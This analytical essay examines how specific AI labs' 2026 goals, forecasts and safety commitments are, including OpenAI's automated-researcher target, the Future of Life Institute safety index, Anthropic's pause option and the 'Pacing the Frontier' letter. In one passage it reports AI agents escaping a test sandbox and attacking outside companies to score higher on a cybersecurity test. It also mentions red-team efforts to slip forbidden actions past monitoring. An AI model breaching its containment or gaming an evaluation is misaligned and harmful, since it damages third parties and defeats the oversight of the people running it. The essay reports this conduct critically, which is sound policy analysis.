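The third goal, a personal AGI for each of the roughly eight billion people on Earth, has the strictest measure in the essay. OpenAI won't have reached it while even one person goes without. But the goal has no deadline, so OpenAI can't miss it. Altman and Pachocki also don't explain what a personal AGI is. If models keep improving, a free chatbot account might count in a few years.

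The essays' comparison to electricity shows that a goal about distribution can be more exact. In the mid-1930s, when only about one American farm in ten had electricity, the federal government set up an agency to lend money for rural power lines. By the early 1950s, about nine in ten farms had it. Anyone could measure the program's progress by counting the farms with electricity.

The word "must" makes the safety sentence sound firm, but its subject is "powerful systems", so it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. OpenAI's safety framework is more specific. As quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it describes halting development of a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, though OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A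 reader who judged OpenAI's safety commitments by the essay alone would underrate them.

Altman and Pachocki use the word "commitment" once for a policy of their own. They write that OpenAI's "first commitment" is "to build AI in service of humanity", and explain that they want to empower people broadly and don't want power to become concentrated. This describes what OpenAI wants but doesn't commit the company to any particular act. They also want an international organization that could slow AI development when needed, which would require governments to act.

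### The goal with a date

OpenAI has worded its March 2028 goal in at least three ways. Altman first said in October 2025 that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. He also warned that the company might totally fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes the 2028 target as a fully autonomous system that could conduct research.

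In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote only that AI systems "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its human researchers. They added that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder took this as a retreat and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". It dropped the earlier hedges but added that the researcher would work under human supervision.

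OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern on time, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result itself.

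OpenAI's September definition of the intern goes back at least to March, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the intern would handle tasks of a few days. But the definition leaves out Altman's 2025 statement that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

The definition also sets no required success rate, so a system could meet it by completing one in ten of the tasks that take a few days, or nine in ten. OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows for such help, which human interns also need. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, was right to specify that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. OpenAI's claim seems reasonable, but the definition is so loose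 that the company could probably have made the claim a few months earlier or later.

On November 18, OpenAI published more figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents were best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79 percent of the time, but they succeeded only 25 percent of the time when writing software for the systems that serve models to users.

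OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reported. In principle, this effect could be large. If agents always succeeded at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 5 to 43 percent would double the overall success rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. The real agents have surely improved, since OpenAI's researchers now give them harder work, but the headline figure doesn't show by how much.

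In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. They were less sure where ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers who work on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) credited people with every central idea. For its successor in November, one of them credited Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with key insights. Another said their own idea had begun to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

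### What "may" and "significant" leave open

If research is measured in hours, the June forecast had already come true by mid-August, 19 months early. OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, or about three quarters of the combined working time, which is surely a significant fraction. But the agents had hardly started choosing what to study, because high-level planning was still a minimal part of their work. As eWeek noted, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

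Intelligence agencies have also had trouble with vague forecasts. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the CIA office responsible, recalled in "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed that analysts tie each phrase to a range of probabilities, with "probable" meaning roughly 75 percent.

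The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, calls such language "vague verbiage". In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner examine an often-mocked prediction from 2007 by Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of getting "any significant market share". Ballmer didn't say how large a share would be significant, and whether he was wrong also depends on whether the market is smartphones or all phones, and in which countries. Tetlock objects that forecasters who use such words can't be proved wrong, so neither they nor their audience learn how good they are.

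OpenAI's "significant fraction" has the same fault as Ballmer's "significant market share". A version that people could score might read like this, with invented numbers:

> We think there is a 70 percent chance that in March 2028 our AI systems will be able to finish at least half of the week-long tasks in our research plans on their own. An outside evaluator will pick 200 of these tasks at random, test the systems on them and publish the results by June 30.

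Picking the tasks from research plans avoids the problem of researchers delegating mostly easy ones. Stating a probability of 70 percent also makes it possible to score the forecast. In the simplest form of the Brier score, which tournaments often use, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. OpenAI would score 0.09 if it was right (0.3 × 0.3) and 0.49 if it was wrong (0.7 × 0.7). Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25 every time. One score proves little, but a company that published 20 such forecasts would have a track record.

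The rewritten sentence is still a forecast, so OpenAI wouldn't have to do anything if it turned out to be wrong. But readers would know how much weight to give the company's next forecast.

### Earlier essays

Altman's "Planning for AGI and Beyond", published in February 2023, was mostly about safety. He wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, but he didn't say when.

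In a response that spring, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be pleased, and then wonder whether such a moment would ever be obvious, whether it had already passed, and why the company would keep pumping oil until then. Alexander objected that OpenAI had not specified what would trigger its promises. He was also glad that it had said so much, and he proposed to thank the company and hold it to its word. That seems the right response to a vague promise that goes further than competitors' promises, as long as somebody does hold the company to it.

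Parts of the 2023 essay were more specific. Altman described a cap on shareholders' returns from OpenAI, meant to reduce the temptation to put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, though its nonprofit arm kept control of the company. Altman had not promised to keep the cap, so he broke no commitment, but readers in 2023 could easily have taken his description as a promise.

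Altman was bolder about capabilities in "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), which contains forecasts for specific years. He wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and he deserves credit for being right. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Codex's contribution to OpenAI's newest model is another example.

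His forecast of systems with novel insights would have been more impressive if he had set a threshold. A month before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices, which people had been trying to do for decades. On a generous reading, systems with novel insights already existed in 2025. His forecast that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world is even looser, since factory robots have done that since the 1960s. He clearly meant something more impressive, but he didn't say what.

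Altman proposed that people first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what humanity really wants in the long term, and then focus on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This is more informative than a promise to be careful, because an outsider could notice if OpenAI made superintelligence widely available without first solving alignment. The June 2026 essay instead describes alignment research and giving everyone a personal AGI as happening at the same time. In September OpenAI wrote that it didn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

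Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025. He wrote that developing superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta wanted to bring a personal version of it to everyone, much as OpenAI promised a year later, but he set no date. Unlike most such essays, his named an opposing view, that of others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on a dole.

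Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "rigorous" about mitigating risks and "careful" about what it released as open source, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The sentence looks like an applause light, but he had argued a year earlier that open models were inherently safer, so "careful" showed that Meta's position was changing. "Rigorous" was less informative, because Meta could use it to describe two very different changes it made to its safety framework in April 2026. It added loss of control to the framework's risks, and it replaced an instruction to stop at the most dangerous capability level with one to develop "with mitigations".

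### Capability, safety and distribution

Nearly all the dates in these four essays concern what AI will be able to do. The clearest exception is Altman's 2023 promise to say more about independent audits later that year. OpenAI kept this small promise in December, when the first version of its safety framework provided for outside audits of its test results.

OpenAI's goals for spreading the benefits are the least specific. In April 2026 it published policy proposals meant to ensure that advanced AI "benefits everyone" (Nusca, 2026). Its public policy agenda of June 3 opens with five principles (OpenAI, 2026). One is "We want a future where everyone can have an excellent life," and nobody would claim to want the opposite. In another, OpenAI says it "will resist" AI's potential to consolidate power in the hands of a few. That is more interesting because OpenAI is one of the few companies that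 might gain this power, but it doesn't specify what it would give up.

The company's progress reports show a similar but smaller difference. OpenAI tracks the success of its agents by month, length of task and type of work, and it also publishes some numbers about safety. TechRadar reported that staff contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research category. OpenAI also disclosed that when it tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power used for one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week. These figures measure the effort OpenAI put into safety and the training it cut back, but not whether its models became safer.

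There are innocent explanations for the difference. A computer can often check the outcome of a research task, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to grade tasks whose true result it could find. Alignment has no agreed unit of measurement, and a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly elsewhere. A precise safety target can also distort a company's priorities, as Karnofsky feared had happened at Anthropic. A company doesn't control taxes, schools or electricity supplies, so it can't promise everyone a share of prosperity by a certain year.

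Altman also gave a good reason in 2025 for publishing the capability dates, saying that openness about the goals was in the public interest because the effects could be so large. OpenAI has since argued that the law should require all leading companies to report their progress toward recursive self-improvement. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the automated researcher, its goals would have looked more balanced, but the public would have known less.

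But difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because people at these companies have set dated safety goals. In a 2025 essay, "The Urgency of Interpretability", Anthropic's Dario Amodei aimed for tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. "Most" and "reliably" would need defining, but the goal has a date and specifies what the tools should do. OpenAI could promise that an outside team would spend a month each year trying to slip forbidden actions past its monitoring, and publish how often it succeeded. It could also promise a fixed amount of free access to its best model in every country where it operates. Commercial incentives probably matter too. An ambitious date for a new capability attracts researchers and investors even if the company misses it, whereas missing a safety date mostly brings bad publicity.

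### Has anyone published a plan?

The Future of Life Institute tries to answer this question twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the institute gathered public documents on nine companies up to June 3 and sent them a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators in six areas and gave each company a letter grade for each area, though some experts did not give every grade. The experts decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

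One of the six areas is "existential safety", which covers a company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but not its advice to governments. The institute asks whether the company has published a detailed plan for keeping such systems under control, criteria for when it would halt development, and a way to stop insiders from using the systems to seize power.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
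|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found no explicit strategy for controlling or aligning AGI at any of the top three companies. These companies got better grades than the rest because they do more research on the problem and support outside researchers. None of the nine companies had published a quantitative safety plan, one that limits the chance of losing control of a system. Nuclear regulators in the United States use such a limit. Their goal is no more than about one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

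The previous edition, in December 2025, had similar results. Companies got Ds and Fs for existential safety (Kulp, 2025), and analysts who studied the report found that no company had a testable plan for keeping humans in control (Euronews, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index and chose the experts, campaigns against racing to superintelligence. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Both indicators belong to the information sharing area, so they can't have lowered any company's grade for existential safety. They do affect the overall grades, and a company could reasonably object to them.

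Whether a company has "no explicit strategy" also depends on what the institute counts as a strategy. In April 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team published a detailed technical report on preventing severe harm from AGI. It proposes two lines of defense against misaligned systems, one inside the model and one in the security around it, and suggests releasing a model only on the basis of a structured argument that it is safe. The index classifies the report as a research agenda, though a more lenient judge might call it a plan. The classification seems fair, because a plan should also bind the company to act on the research, and Google DeepMind has instead weakened its commitment to pause development. According to the institute, the company first said in its safety framework that it "would" put development on hold, then that its response "may involve" doing so, and the latest versions contain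 no such commitment.

In their replies, the companies didn't point to a plan that the panel had missed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered in the survey that it had an internal strategy but hadn't published it, and that solutions in the field were still very uncertain. Outsiders can't hold Z.ai to a strategy they haven't seen, however good it may be. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Because Mistral makes open models, its objection is reasonable for safeguards that depend on controlling a model after release. But that would be a reason to plan more carefully before release, when the company can still decide not to publish the model.

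OpenAI's June essay came out five days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the experts didn't grade it. It would probably have made little difference to the grades, even though its title includes the words "our plan". Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to help solve alignment, but they don't say what OpenAI will do if the automated researcher is built before alignment is solved.

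## The 2026 calls for an option to slow down

In that situation OpenAI could slow down, but it might lose its lead to a competitor. On June 4, 2026, four days before OpenAI's essay appeared, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement by the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Near its end, the post discusses how the whole industry might slow down together and makes four statements that bind Anthropic to very different degrees.

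| What Anthropic wrote | Kind of statement | What a reader would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The world would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development | An opinion | Who should create the option |
| If verification systems existed and others verifiably slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | A forecast about its own conduct | How sure Anthropic is, how much it would slow, and which others have to join |
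| The Anthropic Institute, its in-house research group, "will conduct research" and "take actions" to help build those systems | A weak commitment | Which research and actions, and by when |
| "In the coming months" Anthropic will organize conversations with policymakers, researchers and other companies, and publish the results | A commitment with a loose deadline | Which month is the last |

The conversations are the easiest item to check because Anthropic promised to publish what comes out of them. "In the coming months" sets no exact deadline, but a reader who has seen nothing by mid-2027 could fairly call the promise broken.

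The sentence about what Anthropic "expects" to do is more important and much harder to enforce. If other labs slowed down and Anthropic kept building, it could say that its forecast about itself had been wrong. The expectation also applies only if somebody builds a way of verifying slowdowns and other developers "at or near the frontier" slow down under it. In its safety framework, Anthropic makes firmer promises to delay, though those depend on competitors too.

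Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", which is a good standard for judging such statements. Their own post leaves all three open. The only trigger they gave for Anthropic is that other developers slow down, which is a problem if every developer uses it. If Larkspur and four competitors each intended to slow down once the other four had done so, none would ever start, even if all five were sincere. They need a shared signal that lets them act at the same time.

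Favaro and Clark's condition for lifting the pause was that society and alignment research "keep up" with the technology, but they did not say how to measure this or who would judge it. A fuller proposal might have the five labs stop training larger models on the day an outside evaluator finds that an AI system can run a research project from start to finish. The labs would resume once a second team had spent 60 days trying and failing to make the newest models misbehave unnoticed, and a panel appointed by several governments would settle disputes.

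Nobody had yet designed the pause Anthropic was describing, so the missing details aren't a sign of hypocrisy. But until somebody supplies them, outsiders can't hold the company to its forecast.

### How an option became a demand

Anthropic asked for the option to slow down AI development, but several outlets reported that it had asked for an actual slowdown or pause. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development", and Outlook Business reported that the company had asked its rivals to slow down. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) ran the headline "AI leader Anthropic calls for AI slowdown" directly above an extract in which Anthropic asked only for the option. A center at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had "called upon"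 the major labs to decelerate or temporarily pause.

Other journalists reported the call accurately. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) distinguished the option to pause from a pause itself in its headline, and Scientific American wrote that Anthropic thinks companies "should be ready to slow down". Readers who believed Fortune's version would have credited Anthropic with a demand it never made, and might then have accused it of breaking its word when it continued building AI.

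OpenAI's call on June 8 was less specific than Anthropic's. Altman and Pachocki wrote that there should "ultimately" be an international organization to help reduce catastrophic risk, and that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The organization doesn't exist, and they didn't say when it should be created or what would trigger a slowdown. They also didn't say that OpenAI would obey it, whereas Anthropic at least said what it expected to do.

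Their sentence does pass the reversal test, because some powerful people reject the whole idea. President Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### ControlAI's objection

The day after OpenAI's essay came out, the campaign group ControlAI published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, which argues that both companies are deliberately vague. On ControlAI's account, they acknowledge many possible risks and benefits without committing to specifics. This lets them show concern to worried employees, politicians and members of the public, and ambition to investors and enthusiasts. ControlAI argues that each audience then feels the company shares its priorities, even though the company has promised nothing.

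ControlAI supports this with OpenAI's record on regulation. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would reduce America's advantage over China. OpenAI pushed to override state AI laws that year, then endorsed legislation in Illinois in spring 2026, including a bill that would largely shield it from liability. For Anthropic, ControlAI cites a CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down or pause. "We're going to keep building it," Clark said of the technology.

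ControlAI is right that neither company called for a pause and that OpenAI's sentence did not commit the company to anything. ControlAI's account of OpenAI's shifts on regulation is also fair evidence of a pattern, though the models and the political mood in Washington changed a great deal over those years, and companies sometimes change their minds for such reasons.

The charge fits Anthropic less well. Clark's answer on CNN was very clear and consistent with the post, in which Anthropic expected to slow down only if others did. If the company was trying to please opposing audiences, it also had little success. Outlook Business reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who does not support slowdowns, mocked it for warning of disaster and then racing ahead, writing "you want the government to save us from... you." The AI researcher Gary Marcus, from the opposing side, accused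 Anthropic of promoting "an option they don't actually plan to take" ahead of its stock-market listing. The post also marks a real change of position, since ControlAI itself recalls that two years earlier Amodei had described pausing as the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position".

Favaro and Clark were also fairly specific about why a joint pause is difficult. Several well-funded labs in several countries would all have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Even detecting a violation, which is a lower standard, is harder than with other weapons or technologies. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and electricity have many other uses, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. The post cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, under which American and Soviet inspectors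 watched each other's missiles being destroyed. But the methods and trust behind such agreements took decades to build.

ControlAI has an interest in the view that companies will never restrain themselves, because that view strengthens its case for an international ban on superintelligence. It also doesn't name any members of the "coalition of countries" it calls for, and it describes superintelligence as AI more competent than humans "across the board", which is too vague for an inspector to tell which systems are banned.

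### When one lab should stop alone

Anthropic's reason for waiting on others was that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped.

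Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Irving argues that the labs are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the situation has become so dangerous that it is rational for a lab to stop even if the others don't. He adds that this depends on the level of danger and isn't a tautology.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Larkspur has one competitor and values leading alone at 100, staying level at 90, falling behind at 80 and a catastrophe at 0. In a low-danger world, the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent if both labs build, 2 percent if only one does and 0.5 percent if neither does. In a high-danger world, the chances are 30, 20 and 5 percent. Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives Larkspur's expected scores.

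| Larkspur's choice | Competitor builds | Competitor stops |
|---|---|---|
| Low danger: build | 87.3 | 98.0 |
| Low danger: stop | 78.4 | 89.6 |
| High danger: build | 63.0 | 80.0 |
| High danger: stop | 64.0 | 85.5 |

When the danger is low, the two labs face a prisoner's dilemma. Larkspur does better by building no matter what its competitor does, although both labs would prefer a joint stop (89.6) to a race (87.3). When the danger is high, Larkspur does better by stopping, even if its competitor keeps building.

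The result is sensitive to the numbers chosen, and it can reverse for the reason Anthropic gave. If the competitor is careless, the danger may stay high after Larkspur drops out. If the chance of catastrophe when only the competitor builds is raised to 25 percent, stopping alone scores 60, which is worse than racing. So Irving and Anthropic disagree partly about how dangerous the models are and partly about whether a careful lab makes the race safer by staying in it. Irving also thinks that if one lab stopped, others would find it easier to follow, an effect the table doesn't include. In August, Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

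Anthropic's argument, where it holds, justifies putting conditions on a slowdown but not leaving those conditions undefined. A lab that fears careless competitors has especially strong reason to specify what they would have to do for it to slow down.

### One request and 1,386 signatures

On July 21, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of an isolated test system and attacked other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, over the internet to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several competing labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

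The signatories warned that once AI research is automated, capabilities may advance faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

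This request specifies an actor but little else on the six-part checklist. The US government could "support" an effort by negotiating a treaty or by paying for a workshop, and the signatories set no deadline. They also didn't promise to do anything themselves. Open letters usually don't include such promises, but some of these signatories, including Amodei, run companies that would have to slow down.

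The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and by mid-September there were 1,386. Later signatories included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Nearly half of the first signatories worked at Anthropic. Andrew Trask compared an early list with employee numbers on LinkedIn and found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its AI lab.

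Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition. Anthropic said simply that it supported it. OpenAI said that AI might advance so fast "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, which is a reason to be a little more cautious about reading it as worried staff speaking freely. That month OpenAI also signed a letter in favor of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants to share today's models and pace future research, but ControlAI could reasonably count them as another case of addressing two audiences.

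Some critics suspected that the signatories wanted to keep out smaller competitors or advertise their products. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replies that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes the signatories he knows are sincere. He works at Google, so he is not neutral, but over a thousand engineers and researchers are unlikely to share one hidden commercial motive.

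### What the signatories wanted

The signatories could add personal comments, and 70 had done so by the end of the first day. Their views differ a great deal.

| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" |
| Micah Carroll | OpenAI | The world may soon want a coordinated slowdown, "or an indefinite ban on AI development" |
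| Francesca Surraco | Anthropic | Frontier AI needs binding regulation now |
| Jeremy Hadfield | Anthropic | The current pace isn't dangerous yet, but the option is worth having |
| Grace Atwood | Anthropic | Slowing down means redirecting effort toward safety, not doing less research |
| Dylan Moore | OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Pacing could do more harm than good, but a planned attempt beats a sudden one |
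| Lauren Deason | Meta | "Much more clarity will be needed" about what pacing means |

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who also signed, later said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The word "pace" therefore covers everything from Carroll's possible ban to progress faster than in the summer of 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

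The signatories could all support the letter because it was about building tools and left their use for later. Someone who expects never to slow down can still want the ability to do so. But people who want different slowdowns need somewhat different tools. Inspectors enforcing a ban have to detect any large training run, while inspectors holding labs to half their usual speed have to measure progress, which is harder and requires much more access to each company's research.

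John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that the labs may need ways to coordinate. People who disagree about the details could sign for the same reason. The list of signatories makes support for the general idea common knowledge, but it doesn't show how many of them would accept any particular limit.

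### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. He was glad the letter existed but thought it was "softpedaling", and he went through it clause by clause. Mowshowitz, who had called it the most important open letter in years, replied to him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

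| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge's safety would close it at once | This was the weakest sentence, and he was sad that it wasn't stronger |
| Society "may need" to buy time | "Weasely", though it is the usual price of signatures | Given "may", the signatories should have been able to write something bolder |
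| "Emerging risks" | Readers will think of today's security failures, while many signatories mean human extinction | The phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and rightly so |
| "Security measures" and "oversight" | Useless against a superintelligence that improves itself | They help on the margin and are necessary, even if they aren't sufficient |
| "Pace" | A weasel word | A "very strong move" |

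These objections concern different faults. "May" is a hedge, "emerging risks" is ambiguous, and "pace" is general enough to cover both slowing and stopping. "Pace" is the easiest to defend, because the signatories disagreed about which they wanted and the word accurately describes what they agreed on. "Emerging risks" is harder to defend if Soares is right about how people hear it, because then the public and the signatories are agreeing to different things.

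Soares proposed saying instead that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this version but thought that the word "stop" would have led to far fewer signatures.

Diplomats defend constructive ambiguity on similar grounds, but governments that sign a loose declaration have to carry it out themselves, so each can act on its own reading. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* instead leaves that task to the US government, which can choose what "pace" and "support" mean and has every reason to choose the least demanding reading.

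### What each side assumes

Mowshowitz's defense assumes that blunter wording would have lost many signatories, that a long list of senior names moves policymakers more than exact wording does, and that other people can supply the details later.

The comments support his point about signatures. Hadfield, Moore and Sawyer would probably have hesitated to ask for an option to "stop", and another signatory from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." But there is also evidence against him. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and many other AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, although it made no specific request. The July letter might have been able to mention extinction and keep the word "pace".

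People began to supply the details within days. On August 5, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Of the paper's options, Mowshowitz was most interested in requiring companies to present a structured argument that a system is safe. He also liked requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety work, though OpenAI's 20 percent promise shows how much the meaning of such a share depends on how the total is defined.

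Two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gave the word a different meaning. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would first set thresholds for when automated research becomes severely risky. If a lab crossed one, policy would push it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were unsure whether even this would do more good than harm, so they proposed 23 preparatory steps that should be worth taking either way, including better technology for verifying agreements. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who found the letter's reasons for buying time "a little vague", listed what he would do with the time, including outside audits of AI companies and much better research into how AI behavior develops.

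Soares assumes instead that mild wording leaves readers believing the danger is mild, and that experts who spoke candidly would achieve more than a larger number who didn't. He also thinks support for measures designed for ordinary risks is worth little, because those measures will fail against superintelligence.

Researchers could test his claim about readers by showing the published letter to one group and Soares's version to another, with the same signatures on both, and asking each group how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and what governments should do. The reactions so far are mixed. Nolan called the letter "notably careful and slightly vague", but Wildeford said in another interview that it "almost honestly seems like a call for help". In August Senator Sanders, who had needed no persuading, quoted its warning about losing control when he told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause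 development immediately.

The early evidence on whether a long list of names moves governments is discouraging. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents. These measures may reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), they include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's development of AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Outside government, twelve researchers published a joint study in late November of how the two countries could verify limits on AI (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification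 of Frontier AI*).

Washington's inaction doesn't show that Soares was right, since a blunter letter with 200 signatures might have achieved even less. Mowshowitz's case would be stronger if officials began funding verification research and cited the letter as a reason, or if signatories with different views supported the same detailed bill. Soares's case would be stronger if officials used the letter to justify ordinary security rules and went no further, or if the companies that endorsed "pacing" opposed every bill that defined it numerically.

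## The September 2026 pledges to pace AI development

The companies and employees who asked in June and July for an option to slow down did not say who would use it or when. In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, several people went further. Within ten days, five state legislators told the labs to agree on a common pace, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that he expected voluntary slowdowns, and Anthropic's chief executive published a plan that two of his main rivals endorsed the same day.

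### Three statements and two replies

The legislators who sponsored the frontier AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California wrote first, on September 3. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on every frontier lab to "immediately establish" a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which the labs would negotiate together and third parties could verify.

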